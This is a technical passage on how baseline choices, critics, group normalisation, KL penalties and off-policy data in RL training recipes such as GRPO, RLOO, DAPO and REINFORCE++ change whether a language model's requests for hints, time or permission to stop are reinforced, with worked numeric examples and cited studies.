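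### How the height of the baseline affects habits

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the height of the baseline matters even when two baselines give the same average update and equal noise. With a low baseline, most rewards exceed it, so most updates make the model more likely to repeat whatever it just did, which the paper calls committal behaviour. A high baseline has the opposite effect because most rewards fall below it.

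They demonstrated this on bandits, toy problems in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a payoff. One bandit had three options that paid 1, 0.7 and 0. The learner started with a 0.6% chance of picking the best option and an 87.6% chance of picking the worst. The researchers found the baseline that minimised the noise, then raised or lowered it by 0.5 to get two baselines with equal noise. They ran each setting fifteen times. With the lower baseline, the learner soon settled on a single option, which in some runs was the one paying 0.7. With the higher baseline, all fifteen runs ended on the best option, though progress could be slower. The minimum-noise baseline sometimes led to the wrong option.

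An even simpler bandit had two options that gave rewards of 1 and 0, with a baseline of −1. The zero-reward option had an advantage of +1, so choosing it made the learner more likely to choose it again. Depending on the step size, 5, 14 or 22 of 100 runs ended on that option. Chung and colleagues proved that with any fixed baseline below zero, the learner can keep choosing it forever.

The same thing happened in a small maze of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1. Low baselines made the agent settle on a route early, and the lowest left it on one that reached no goal. Agents with higher baselines earned more reward, although they never fully settled on the best route.

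Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, explain why the current average reward makes a good baseline. They consider a learner that happens to sample the same mediocre option every time. Without a baseline, the probability of sampling any other option shrinks exponentially, so fast that the learner may never sample one. With the average reward as the baseline, that probability shrinks no faster than 1/t after t steps, which is slow enough that every option eventually gets sampled again. As one option comes to dominate, the average reward approaches that option's reward, so its advantage approaches zero.

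The learner can take a long time to settle on the best option. In their simulation with twenty options, it began with an 88% probability of choosing an option worth 0.95, while the best option was worth 0.97 but had very noisy rewards. The learner stayed near 0.95 for about eight million updates before it moved to the best option. A guarantee that it will eventually get there is of little use to a developer whose run lasts a few thousand updates.

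These results also may not carry over directly to GRPO and RLOO. Most of them concern the natural policy gradient, which, unlike those methods, divides each step in these bandits by the probability of the sampled action, so a rare choice can cause an enormous step. For the ordinary policy gradient, Chung and colleagues proved that the learner converges to the better of two options, but they also observed runs that stayed near the worse one for a long time when the baseline was negative.

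Whether an update tends to strengthen or weaken a request depends on how the baseline compares with the reward the model can expect when it asks. At the stuck point, the prompt's average of 0.6 is too high by 0.4, so each update tends to weaken whatever the model just did. After a successful repair, the same baseline is too low. If a model that has already passed its own tests asks for a message to be passed on to the maintainer, and the message has no effect on the score, the request is usually in an episode with a positive advantage. Not asking would usually be reinforced too, so a run could drift into either habit by luck. The expected push is zero both at the stuck point and after a successful repair, but harmless requests seem more likely to become habits when the model makes them while things are going well. This is an inference from the bandit results, and no experiment cited here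 tests it on requests.

### Comparing the request with its own alternatives

Critic-free methods give the whole rollout one advantage, so a bug from minute ten lowers the advantage of the request at minute twenty-five. A critic removes most of this effect by predicting the reward from each point in the episode. At the point where the model is stuck, a perfect critic would predict 0.2 if the hints were useless. If the hints were good, it would predict 0.41, the average of 0.5 after asking and 0.2 after carrying on without asking, weighted by how often the model does each.

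| Hints | Baseline at the stuck point | Average advantage if it asks | Average advantage if it carries on | Expected push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 0.6 (prompt average) | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Useless | 0.2 (critic) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.6 (prompt average) | −0.1 | −0.4 | +0.063 |
| Good | 0.41 (critic) | +0.09 | −0.21 | +0.063 |

With the critic, the advantage on the request is positive if asking does better than the alternative at that point and negative if it does worse, so fewer individual updates push the wrong way. The expected push stays the same.

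If a critic's error depends only on the text before the request, it averages out like any other misplaced baseline. But many PPO implementations also use the critic's prediction after a step as a partial substitute for the final reward. If the critic has learned to predict success after the words "hint granted", that prediction alone can reinforce a useless request. *RLVP* (2026) cites earlier findings that learned value functions assign credit unreliably, and prefers penalties that a program can check. But *Learning Without Critics?* compared GRPO with PPO in classical reinforcement learning environments and found learned critics essential for long-horizon tasks. Hu and colleagues also accept that a learned value model can divide credit between the turns of a long task better than their own method.

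A turn-level comparison replaces the critic's prediction with more sampling. The training process saves the transcript at the stuck point, runs several continuations from it, and compares their rewards. The choice then follows the same text in every continuation, so the covariance formula applies again. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar procedure to measure a single token's value. It takes the average reward of continuations sampled from just after the token and subtracts the average reward of those sampled from just before it. For a good hint, that difference would be 0.5 − 0.41 = 0.09, the same as the perfect critic's advantage.

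The drawback of branching is the extra work and compute it requires. Mathematics problems are easy to branch because the transcript contains their full state. To branch a coding episode at minute twenty-five, the developer must also restore the files and running programs as they were at that point, and then run every continuation.

Some training recipes use rules to adjust the credit for part of an episode. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training that flags malformed tool calls and other format errors, because outcome-based rewards can reinforce faulty intermediate steps. Flagged tokens get no reinforcement when the episode's advantage is positive. When it is negative, a multiplier increases their penalty, and the recipe reduces the penalty on the remaining tokens to compensate. This breaks the condition that makes a baseline neutral, because the adjustment depends on what the model did. For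 example, if episodes succeed half the time with or without a malformed request, the request's advantages of +0.5 and −0.5 would normally average zero. With a multiplier of 2, they become 0 and −1, which average −0.5, so training discourages the request even though it doesn't affect the score. The rule is meant to do this, but a badly written rule could suppress good requests in the same way.

### How penalties spread to other text

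Because a real network shares its weights across tokens, a penalty in one episode can also change behaviour in another.

To measure how much this matters, Cheng and colleagues recorded each token's log-probability before and after single GRPO updates. For nearly half of the tokens, it moved in the opposite direction to their rollout's advantage. The proportions of tokens whose log-probability rose and fell were very similar in successful and failed rollouts. The pattern largely disappeared when the researchers trained only on successful rollouts, which suggests that it comes from interactions between successful and failed ones.

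Their analysis traces these interactions mainly to pairs of identical tokens that the model predicted with low confidence. The strength of each interaction includes a factor of (1 − p) for each token, where p is the probability the model gave it. Two requests with a probability of 0.7 therefore have a combined factor of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, while two requests at 0.99 have 0.0001. If an uncertain request appears in both a successful and a failed rollout, the success can raise the probability of the same words in the failed one.

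Cancellation between rollouts also seems to separate useful text from useless text. Tokens whose probability rose had a higher estimated value than those whose probability fell, whether they came from successful or failed rollouts. This gap shrank, and sometimes reversed, when nearly all the rollouts in a group had the same outcome. The experiments show that the sign of an episode's advantage is a poor guide to whether a given token in it becomes more or less likely, but they used mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, so they don't show what happens to a tool call for more time.

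Penalties on failed episodes sometimes limit or reverse the gains from successful ones. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied questions that small models had answered both rightly and wrongly. For each question, they applied one GRPO update to a fresh copy of the model and measured the change in the probability of the right answers. That probability barely rose for some questions and fell for others. When they removed the penalties on wrong answers, the gains were often several times larger.

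The trouble came mostly from wrong answers that were nearly right. One question asks for the number of odd primes below 30, which is nine. A failed rollout correctly picked out the primes from its list of odd numbers, but the list stopped at 27, so it missed 29 and answered eight. The update penalised every token in the rollout, including the words and steps that a correct answer also needs. In the same way, if the model makes a well-worded request for a hint in an episode that fails for unrelated reasons, the penalty may lower the probability of similar requests in episodes where a hint would lead to success.

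Removing all penalties isn't the remedy. On one mathematics model, Deng and colleagues found that training only on successes lowered the average score by 1.3 points compared with ordinary GRPO. Reducing the penalty only for the tokens most likely to harm correct answers raised it by 0.8 points.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Groups in Critic-Free RLVR*, argue that the group's underlying function, beyond supplying a baseline, is to prevent false penalties of this kind. *TTPO* (2026) describes how this works in ordinary GRPO, where successful rollouts reinforce the correct steps that failed rollouts penalise. Its own method applied GRPO only to the failures, which removed this offsetting reinforcement, so it penalised only the half of the tokens that looked most responsible for the error. Wu and colleagues also filter tokens in failed rollouts, which let them train stably on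 one rollout per prompt. They report similar results to group methods on reasoning and better ones on agent tasks.

The closest evidence on disappearing requests comes from tool calls. Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that could call a Python tool while solving mathematics problems. Under GRPO, it stopped calling the tool within about 200 updates. Under their own method, it still made 3.25 calls per episode after 600 updates and scored 37.0% on average, compared with 30.3% under GRPO. Penalties for failed episodes can't alone explain why the calls disappeared, because they also disappeared when the researchers left out the penalties and trained only on successes. The average score then fell to 9.8%. The GRPO run also differed from theirs in several respects, and a larger model kept using the tool under GRPO, though less than under their method.

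*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) suggests that tool use may be especially fragile because search results, error messages and other tool replies differ from the text on which the model was first trained. This makes the model's next tokens less certain and its training updates more volatile. A message granting a request could have the same effect if its format is unfamiliar.

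### Failed attempts that training reinforces

With partial credit, a failed episode may not push against the request it contains, because its advantage may not be negative. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge which of two candidate solutions was correct. Correct judgements earned 0.5 or 1, and wrong ones earned −1 or −2 depending on how far off they were. In one example, a wrong judgement scored −1 but its group averaged −1.125, which would happen if seven rollouts scored −1 and one scored −2, so its advantage was +0.125. In one early training batch, 18% of the rollouts were failures with positive advantages.

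A low-reward episode can still reinforce the request it contains if the other rollouts score even lower. Suppose the broken library passes four of its twenty tests before any repair. Two of eight rollouts open by asking for permission to stop. The developer agrees, and the untouched library scores 0.2. The other six attempt the repair, but leave the library worse and score 0.1. The group's mean is 0.125, so the rollouts that asked to stop have an advantage of +0.075, and the push on the request is about +0.019. GRPO divides by the group's small standard deviation, which raises the push to about +0.43. The model therefore learns to ask to stop, even though no rollout repaired anything.

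CoRPO stops the baseline from falling below a minimum score for acceptable work. In the judging task that minimum was 0, which changed the wrong judgement's advantage from +0.125 to −1. After training on code, CoRPO did slightly worse than GRPO on new coding problems (65.5% against 67.1%) and slightly better on mathematics (61.7% against 60.2%).

A negative advantage for every failure still doesn't mean that training discourages what the failures contain. With a minimum of 0.5 in the library example, the rollouts that asked to stop have an advantage of −0.3 and the attempted repairs have −0.4. If the model's probability of asking to stop is 0.25, matching its share of the group, the push is

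$$\tfrac{1}{8}\big[2\times(-0.3)\times 0.75+6\times(-0.4)\times(-0.25)\big]\approx+0.019,$$

exactly as before. The higher baseline penalises both choices, but it penalises the attempted repairs more. What would reverse the push is a better alternative: if just one of the six attempts had repaired the library completely, their average would have been 0.25, and training would have favoured trying over asking to stop.

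## Checking which baseline and training recipe is in use

The training configuration determines what a training method does to a request, because it sets which rewards go into the baseline and what else the code does to the advantage. The method's name isn't enough to tell, since the same name can cover different baselines.

One group can test every recipe. The coding model decides at the start whether to ask for an hour, and asks with probability 0.9. In this group all eight rollouts ask, get the hour and pass, so each scores 1. The model always passes this prompt, whether or not it asks. Across the batch of prompts, half of the rollouts pass. The gradient for asking is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so each rollout pushes the request's logit by a tenth of its advantage. All eight rollouts ask in 43% of the groups for this prompt.

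### Where the baseline comes from

With the group's mean as the baseline, every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0, so the policy-gradient term is also 0. RLOO's leave-one-out mean gives the same result because the other seven rollouts also average 1.

A batch-wide mean doesn't adjust for how easy each prompt is. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can sample each prompt just once and compare its reward with the average of a large batch, typically 1,024 rollouts or more. Here that average is 0.5, so each of the eight rollouts has an advantage of +0.5 and pushes the request up by 0.05. The rollouts beat the average only because the prompt is easy.

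With no baseline, the advantage equals the reward, and each rollout pushes the request up by 0.1. Training only on successes also gives +0.1, because fine-tuning on a rollout raises the log-probability of its tokens with a weight of 1. The standard version is RAFT, which samples several answers to each prompt, keeps the highest-scoring ones and fine-tunes the model on them. However, a recipe that ignores failures may still use a group baseline. *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?* (Carrino, Sassella and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of GRPO that sets negative advantages to zero. In the test group, every advantage would already be zero before this step, so training would not push the request up or down.

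These pushes all average to zero over samples, because the one rollout in ten that doesn't ask also passes and pushes the other way nine times as hard. The recipes differ in how much a single group can change the probability of the request by chance.

The average is zero for any recipe that calculates the advantage from scores alone, as long as asking doesn't affect the scores and the current model wrote the rollouts (on-policy training). This holds even for recipes that discard failures. With graded scores, though, a recipe can reinforce asking even if asking doesn't change the average score. For example, if asking leads to a score of 0 or 1 with equal chance and not asking always leads to 0.5, RAFT will reinforce asking because it will keep mostly rollouts in which the model asked and scored 1.

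Results for RAFT, which trains only on successes, vary between studies. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that averaged 56.1% on mathematics with an improved RAFT and 56.3% with GRPO. Carrino and colleagues trained a much smaller Qwen model, whose average fell from 19.8% to 8.7% with RAFT and rose to 25.6% with GRPO.

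Xiong and colleagues also ran plain REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline. Under that scheme, if all eight rollouts in a group asked and failed, each would push the request down by 0.1. They found that training on all-wrong groups can do serious harm, and that GRPO's lead over plain REINFORCE came mostly from ignoring those groups.

With a critic, the result depends on its prediction before the request. An accurate critic predicts 1 on this prompt, so the advantage is 0. If the critic predicts only the batch's overall success rate, 0.5, the push is +0.05. In both cases, the average is zero if the advantage is the final reward minus that prediction.

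Some PPO code lets the critic's later predictions partly replace the final reward, and a setting called λ controls how much. At λ = 1, these predictions have no effect, assuming that later rewards aren't discounted. At λ = 0.95, a reward 100 tokens after the request has a weight of under 1%. At λ = 0, a critic that overrates granted episodes by 0.05 produces an average push of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.05 = +0.0045. This push doesn't average out to zero because the error depends on whether the model asked.

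### What the code divides by

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation doesn't change the test group's advantages. The standard deviation is zero, but the code adds a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, so the advantages stay at zero.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation matters in nearly uniform groups. If seven rollouts pass and one fails, the successes get +0.38 each and the failure gets −2.65. Hu and colleagues warn that advantages explode when the rewards in a group are similar. An advantage can be far larger than the differences in reward that produced it, so small score bonuses need care, but in a group of eight its magnitude cannot exceed √7, or about 2.65.

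Dividing by the deviation of the whole batch avoids this. If scores are right-or-wrong and half the rollouts pass, that deviation is 0.5, so the basic version of REINFORCE++ doubles the test group's advantage to +1 and the push to +0.1. If only 5% of the batch passed, the same group would get an advantage of about +4.4 and a push of +0.44.

REINFORCE++ also has a variant for groups, which subtracts the group's mean reward and then standardises over the batch. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) calls this two-step normalisation. The first step gives the test group an advantage of zero, and the second keeps it at zero because the batch mean of group-centred rewards is also zero. If the code averages over tokens instead of rollouts, long rollouts count for more, and the advantage can be slightly different from zero. This variant averaged 24.1% on mathematics problems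 with a Python tool, compared with 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO.

These choices appear as settings in the training software:

- In AReaL's *PPO, GRPO, and Related Algorithms*, the documentation of an open-source training system, `mean_level` and `std_level` can each be set to the group, the batch or nothing. By default, AReaL divides advantages by the batch deviation.
- inclusionAI's *grpo series* lists the same settings along with `mean_leave1out`, which excludes the current rollout from the mean.
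- verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* turns off the group deviation with `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo: False`.
- SWIFT's *REINFORCE++* uses the name `reinforce_plus_plus` for the variant that subtracts the group's mean. Someone who knew only the method's name might expect a push of +0.1 on the test group, when the setting actually gives 0.

### Mixing two means, or discarding the group

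A group of four or eight gives a noisy estimate of how hard a prompt is. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, reduce the noise by pulling each group's mean towards the batch mean:

$$b=(1-\lambda)\,\bar r_{\text{group}}+\lambda\,\bar r_{\text{batch}}$$

This λ, which is different from the critic's, is approximately the within-group noise divided by the sum of that noise and the true variation between prompts. The baseline therefore gives the batch mean more weight when groups are small or prompts are similar. Zeng and colleagues exclude the current rollout from the group mean and the current prompt from the batch mean, so the baseline doesn't depend on the action being scored, and subtracting it doesn't change the average update.

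In the test group, the advantage is 1 − (1 − λ) × 1 − λ × 0.5 = 0.5λ. If the batch has 64 prompts with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, λ is about 0.22 for groups of eight, and each rollout pushes the request up by 0.011. For groups of four, λ is about 0.39 and the push is 0.02. A shrinkage baseline can therefore move a request in a uniform group, but the movement is random and averages out. In experiments with four rollouts per question, Zeng and colleagues found that the shrinkage baseline gave less noisy updates and better results than RLOO.

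Dynamic sampling discards uniform groups. *DAPO* (2025) keeps sampling prompts until the batch contains only groups with both right and wrong answers. The test group never reaches the optimiser, so its push is 0. AlphaApollo's *RL Training* gives the verl setting as `filter_groups.enable`.

Under a group-mean baseline, a uniform group contributes nothing. Replacing uniform groups with mixed ones therefore increases the average push per training step without changing its sign. If 40% of a prompt's groups are mixed, keeping only those makes the average push from each group on that prompt 2.5 times as large. A useful request becomes common faster, and the average push on a useless one is still zero.

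*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) objects that, on hard prompts, the filter enlarges the average advantage of wrong answers much more than that of right ones. With a 10% success rate and groups of eight, the factor is about 1.9 for wrong answers and almost exactly 1 for right ones. But this happens because the filter removes wrong answers whose advantage was zero. The advantages within each remaining group still add up to zero, so the imbalance doesn't bias the comparison between asking and not asking.

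The filter's benefit depends on the data. In the DAPO experiments, it raised the score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50, the largest gain of any component. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that it made each step take over 25% longer without reliably improving accuracy. However, the filter described in that paper can remove the correct answers from a group, whereas DAPO's rule drops whole groups.

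### Recipes that restore a signal in uniform groups

Some recipes train on uniform groups deliberately, and for a habit that appears in every rollout, they make the biggest difference.

Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, introduced RL-ZVP, which behaves like GRPO on mixed groups but replaces the zero advantages in uniform ones. The replacement for token t of rollout i depends on the entropy H, a measure of how undecided the model was at that token:

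$$A_{i,t}=\begin{cases}\alpha H_{i,t} & \text{if every rollout passed}\\[2pt] -\alpha\left(\max_k H_{i,k}-H_{i,t}\right) & \text{if every rollout failed}\end{cases}$$

The scaling factor α is 0.1. If the decision to ask is a single choice with probability p = 0.9, its entropy is 0.325. Each rollout in the test group then has an advantage of 0.0325 on that decision and pushes the request up by about 0.003. At p = 0.99, the push is only 0.00006. RL-ZVP therefore reinforces a request found in every successful rollout, but the effect shrinks as the request's probability approaches 1.

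Even this small push disappears on average if asking has no effect on success. The entropy depends on the text before the choice, so a rollout that didn't ask would have the same advantage of 0.0325, with the opposite effect.

In all-failing groups, the formula also uses the highest entropy anywhere in the rollout, which may come after the request. Suppose asking leads to longer, more exploratory work whose entropy peaks at 4, while entropy peaks at 3 in rollouts without a request. The advantage on the decision is −0.37 for asking and −0.27 for not asking, and the average push is 0.9 × 0.1 × (−0.1) = −0.009. RL-ZVP would discourage the request even though both choices always fail. This follows from the formula, but Le and colleagues didn't test it.

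The experiments compared RL-ZVP with GRPO on six mathematics tests. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 33.9% accuracy with RL-ZVP and 31.1% with GRPO, and an 8-billion-parameter one averaged 55.1% and 49.9%. Uniform groups made up between 30% and 99% of each batch. On the harder data, the larger model solved only about 2% of problems at first, so dynamic sampling needed about fifty times as many samples to fill a batch. Dynamic sampling used roughly one and a half times as many rollouts as GRPO but completed 32 updates, compared with GRPO's 1,056.

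When Le and colleagues removed the entropy scaling and used advantages of +1 and −1, almost all of the gain over GRPO disappeared. That version would give the test group a push of +0.1, about thirty times RL-ZVP's. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) later trained only on uniform groups and outperformed RL-ZVP by 3.2% on average by replacing entropy with a different estimate of whether each token was correct.

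AVSPO, from He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, adds invented rewards to a uniform group before calculating its mean and deviation. There is no text behind these rewards, so the optimiser trains only on the real rollouts. With K virtual rewards, numbered from k = 1 to K, the values are

$$v_k=\begin{cases}1-\dfrac{k}{K+1} & \text{if every rollout passed}\\[6pt] 0.1\cdot\dfrac{K-k+1}{K} & \text{if every rollout failed}\end{cases}$$

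K is the group size times the square root of the share of uniform groups in the batch, rounded up. The method acts only when that share exceeds a threshold, which starts at 50% and adapts during training.

If 60% of groups are uniform, K is 7 and the virtual rewards run from 7/8 down to 1/8. These and the eight real rewards of 1 have a mean of 0.77 and a standard deviation of 0.30. Each real rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.77)/0.30, or about +0.77, and pushes the request up by 0.077. That is over twenty times the push from RL-ZVP and nearly as large as the push with no baseline.

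If all eight rollouts had failed, the push would be −0.077. The virtual rewards would be much smaller, at most 0.1, but dividing by the deviation cancels the difference. Since the advantages still depend only on scores, both pushes average out if asking doesn't affect success. A single update can still greatly strengthen or weaken a universal habit, and which it does depends only on whether the prompt was easy or hard.

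For models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, He and colleagues report that AVSPO cut the share of uniform groups without a usable signal from 28–45% to 11–18% and raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points. They acknowledge that the virtual rewards bias the update but argue that a biased signal is better than none.

### KL penalties and entropy bonuses

A recipe can also move a request when the rewards contribute nothing. For a KL penalty of strength β, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy at which training would settle:

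$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Here π₀ is the reference model and R is the reward. If every output earns the same reward, the exponential factor cancels and the request rate settles at the reference model's rate, whether that is lower or higher than the current rate.

For the decision to ask, the pull on the logit is

$$-\beta\,p(1-p)\,(\ell-\ell_{\text{ref}}),$$

where ℓ is the current logit and ℓ_ref the reference model's. Suppose the reference model asks 60% of the time and β is 0.01, the value in AlphaApollo's example command. At p = 0.9, the average pull is −0.0016. This is much weaker than the chance pushes of 0.05 or 0.1, but it survives averaging and continues until the rates match.

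A real benefit from the request can also easily outweigh the KL penalty. In the formula for the optimum, a reward gap of Δ shifts the logit by Δ/β. With β at 0.01, a gap of 0.05 shifts it by 5, which raises the probability of the request from 60% to 99.5%. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that any positive β keeps the balance point strictly between never and always, but a weak penalty can leave it very close to either. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* adds that the target itself tends to be concentrated when rewards are equal and the penalty is weak. With equal rewards, if the reference model already asks 95% of the time, the target does too.

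The advantages depend on where the code applies the KL penalty. GRPO normally puts it in the loss, separately from the advantage, while SWIFT's `kl_in_reward` setting subtracts it from the reward. With that setting, eight successful rollouts no longer tie exactly, because each has drifted from the reference model by a slightly different amount. If the code then divides by the group's standard deviation, these tiny differences become advantages of ordinary size. When every rollout in the group makes the request, the advantages still add up to zero, so the request is neither reinforced nor discouraged overall, but the rest of the text is trained on noise from the penalty.

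An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading probability more evenly across its options. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference model. When there are two options, the bonus pulls the probability of each towards 50%, so it makes a request made 90% of the time less common and one made 10% of the time more common, whatever the rewards.

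Many recipes have neither term. DAPO removes the KL penalty because a reasoning model is supposed to move far from its starting point, and verl's instructions for Dr. GRPO also switch it off. If a request drifts by chance, nothing in such a run brings it back.

### Training on another model's transcripts

In the cases so far, the current model generated every rollout. When the rollouts come from another model, or from a much older version of the same one, the baseline's value also changes the average update.

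Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with a simple rule, AsymRE, which uses reward minus a fixed baseline V on transcripts from another policy. Let m be the rate at which the transcripts contain the request, p the rate at which the model in training would make it, and r̄ the transcripts' average reward. The average push is then

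$$\underbrace{m(1-m)\,\Delta}_{\text{effect of the reward gap}}+\underbrace{(\bar r-V)(m-p)}_{\text{copying}}.$$

When a model trains on its own fresh rollouts, m equals p and the copying term is zero, so the baseline's height doesn't matter on average. When it trains on another model's transcripts, the copying term can dominate.

Suppose an old model asked for the hour in 90% of its transcripts, a new model asks 20% of the time, every transcript was successful, and asking made no difference. With V = 0, the average push is 1 × (0.9 − 0.2) = +0.7. With V = 0.5, it is +0.35. Both pushes continue until the new model also asks 90% of the time, when m − p reaches zero. This matches Arnal and colleagues' theorem that the policy converges to the one that produced the data when all rewards are equal and V is below them.

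A baseline above the average reward reverses the copying and pushes the model away from the old model's rate. If the transcripts averaged a reward of 0.2 and V were 0.5, the push would be −0.3 × 0.7 = −0.21. Arnal and colleagues prove that once V reaches the average reward, the set of behaviours the model retains shrinks abruptly, usually to one. They recommend a low baseline because a model has less to learn from mistakes it wouldn't have made, and their experiments with bandits and two language models supported this.

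Fine-tuning on successful transcripts is equivalent to setting V = 0. The new model learns to make requests at whatever rate they appear in the retained transcripts, even if granting them never helped. Keeping only the successes can also shift this rate away from the old model's. If the old model made a request in 90% of its attempts, and passed 60% of those but only 30% of attempts without a request, then 95% of the successes contain a request, and the new model learns to ask at that rate. A developer who wants a different rate has to edit or reweight the transcripts.

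Subtracting the group's mean reward prevents this copying because it makes the average advantage zero, which removes the copying term and leaves only the reward gap. Another remedy is importance sampling, which weights each token by how likely the current model is to produce it relative to the model that generated it. This restores the original average, but the weights become very noisy when the two models differ a lot.

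Copying also happens on a small scale when a model trains for several steps on one batch of its own rollouts, as RAFT does with its successes. After the first step, the test group is slightly out of date and all eight of its rollouts still contain the request, so each further step moves the model towards asking every time. Xiong and colleagues found that training only on successes quickly reduced the model's entropy, and that GRPO eventually overtook this method.

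### Whether the advantage update narrows behaviour by itself

Mode collapse is a trained model's tendency to settle on one kind of output when several would work. In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout) and MichaelEinhorn (2023) argue that the advantage formula itself encourages it. Turner made the theoretical argument.

In Turner's example, a model completes "We had a" with "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for 0.5. The value estimate starts at zero and is set to the latest reward after each completion. The first "wedding" gets an advantage of +1, which raises its probability from 50% to 73%. When the model then tries "party", the advantage is −0.5 and the estimate drops to 0.5. The next "wedding" gets an advantage of +0.5, although the model has learned nothing new about weddings. This cycle can repeat forever, so a fixed difference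 in reward produces unlimited reinforcement.

Turner proposed subtracting the predicted value of the action taken. Once that prediction is accurate, the advantage is zero and the updates stop. In the example, the probability of "wedding" ends at about 62%. If a request raised the score from 0.50 to 0.51, the same rule would raise the probability of making the request from 50% to just over 50%. An ordinary policy gradient without a KL penalty would keep reinforcing the request until the model nearly always asked.

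One commenter replied that the advantage formula is sound, but the value estimate never settles because its learning rate is constant. The commenter thought the main problem was that the model explores too little. Turner answered that the modified rule converges even with a constant learning rate. The commenter is right that the value estimate oscillates, but even an accurate baseline doesn't stop the reinforcement, because the average push of p(1 − p)Δ stays positive as long as there is a gap.

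The same commenter also objected that near-certainty is desirable once the better option is known, since nobody would want a permanent mixture of ice cream and slaps in the face. Turner replied that reward shapes how a model makes decisions and shouldn't be read as a statement of what is best.

The experimental evidence is weak. Einhorn used the new rule to train a tiny transformer on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model did not settle on one strategy, but results varied between trials and it may have been drifting towards random play. Turner now thinks that training on human feedback contributes less to mode collapse in language models than he had believed.

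If asking doesn't change the score, Turner's mechanism has little to work with. Whichever option the model happens to sample first gains something, and then the value estimate matches the reward and the advantages stay at zero. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, make a stronger claim, that collapse occurs even between equally good outcomes. They show that the log of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at the rate

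$$p_i a_i-p_j a_j,$$

where a is each outcome's advantage. If every outcome has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and nothing changes. But if some attempts fail, the successful outcomes have positive advantages, and the more common of them grows faster.

Unequal practice can lead training to reinforce a request. Suppose the model asks 90% of the time and passes half of its attempts whether or not it asks. If we treat each combination of asking or not asking and passing or failing as a separate outcome, one update with a step size of 1 leaves the asking rate at about 90%. But it raises the pass rate to 61% after asking and only 51% after not asking, because the model practised nine times as often after asking. Later updates will reinforce the request because of this gap of about 0.10. The gap should be smaller in a real language model, whose skills carry over between the two situations,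 but nobody has measured it.

Sinha and colleagues prevent this collapse by dividing each reward by the outcome's share of the group. If the outcome were defined to include whether the model asked, a group with seven successful requests and one success without a request would push strongly against asking. They also say that KL penalties only oppose the collapse and must be tuned carefully. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a small gap raised the probability of the request to 99.5% under a weak penalty.

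### The recipes compared

The table gives each recipe's effect on the test group. All eight rollouts in this group ask and pass, the model asks with probability 0.9, and half of the batch passes. The last column gives the average over samples when asking has no effect on the score. The values all follow from the formulas.

| Recipe | Advantage on the request | Push per rollout | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
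| Group mean (GRPO, Dr. GRPO) or leave-one-out (RLOO) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group mean, then batch deviation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dynamic sampling (DAPO) | group discarded | 0 | 0 |
| Shrinkage baseline, λ = 0.22 | +0.11 | +0.011 | 0 |
| Batch mean | +0.5 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Batch mean and batch deviation (basic REINFORCE++) | +1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| No baseline | +1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Successes only, fresh rollouts | +1 | +0.1 | 0 |
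| Accurate critic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Critic that predicts 0.5, with its λ = 1 | +0.5 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Critic that overrates grants, with its λ below 1 | depends on the critic | depends on the critic | upward |
| RL-ZVP | +0.03 | +0.003 | 0 if all pass; can be nonzero if all fail |
| AVSPO, 60% of groups uniform | +0.77 | +0.077 | 0 |
| KL penalty in the loss | none | separate from the reward | towards the reference model's rate |
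| Entropy bonus | none | separate from the reward | towards even odds |
| Successes from another model's transcripts | +1 | +0.1 | towards the transcripts' rate |

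## Allowing for chance and for biased updates

A request that doesn't affect the score has an expected push of zero, but it can still spread or die out, either by chance or because some training code departs from the formula behind that expectation.

### How far chance can carry a request

Suppose four of eight rollouts ask for an hour, four of the eight pass, and asking has nothing to do with passing. By chance, the askers and the others get two passes each in 51% of groups. One side gets three passes in 46% of groups and all four in 3%. So nearly half of the groups push the request up or down by 0.125 or 0.25, although the true reward gap is zero.

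With the group's mean as the baseline, the standard deviation of the push from one group is

$$\sqrt{\frac{G-1}{G^2}\;p(1-p)\,v}$$

where v is the variance of the rewards, or 0.25 if half of the rollouts pass. For a request that the model makes half the time, in groups of eight, this comes to 0.083. A request that truly raised the average score by 0.05 would get an expected push of only 0.011, so a single group is almost worthless as evidence of whether the request helps.

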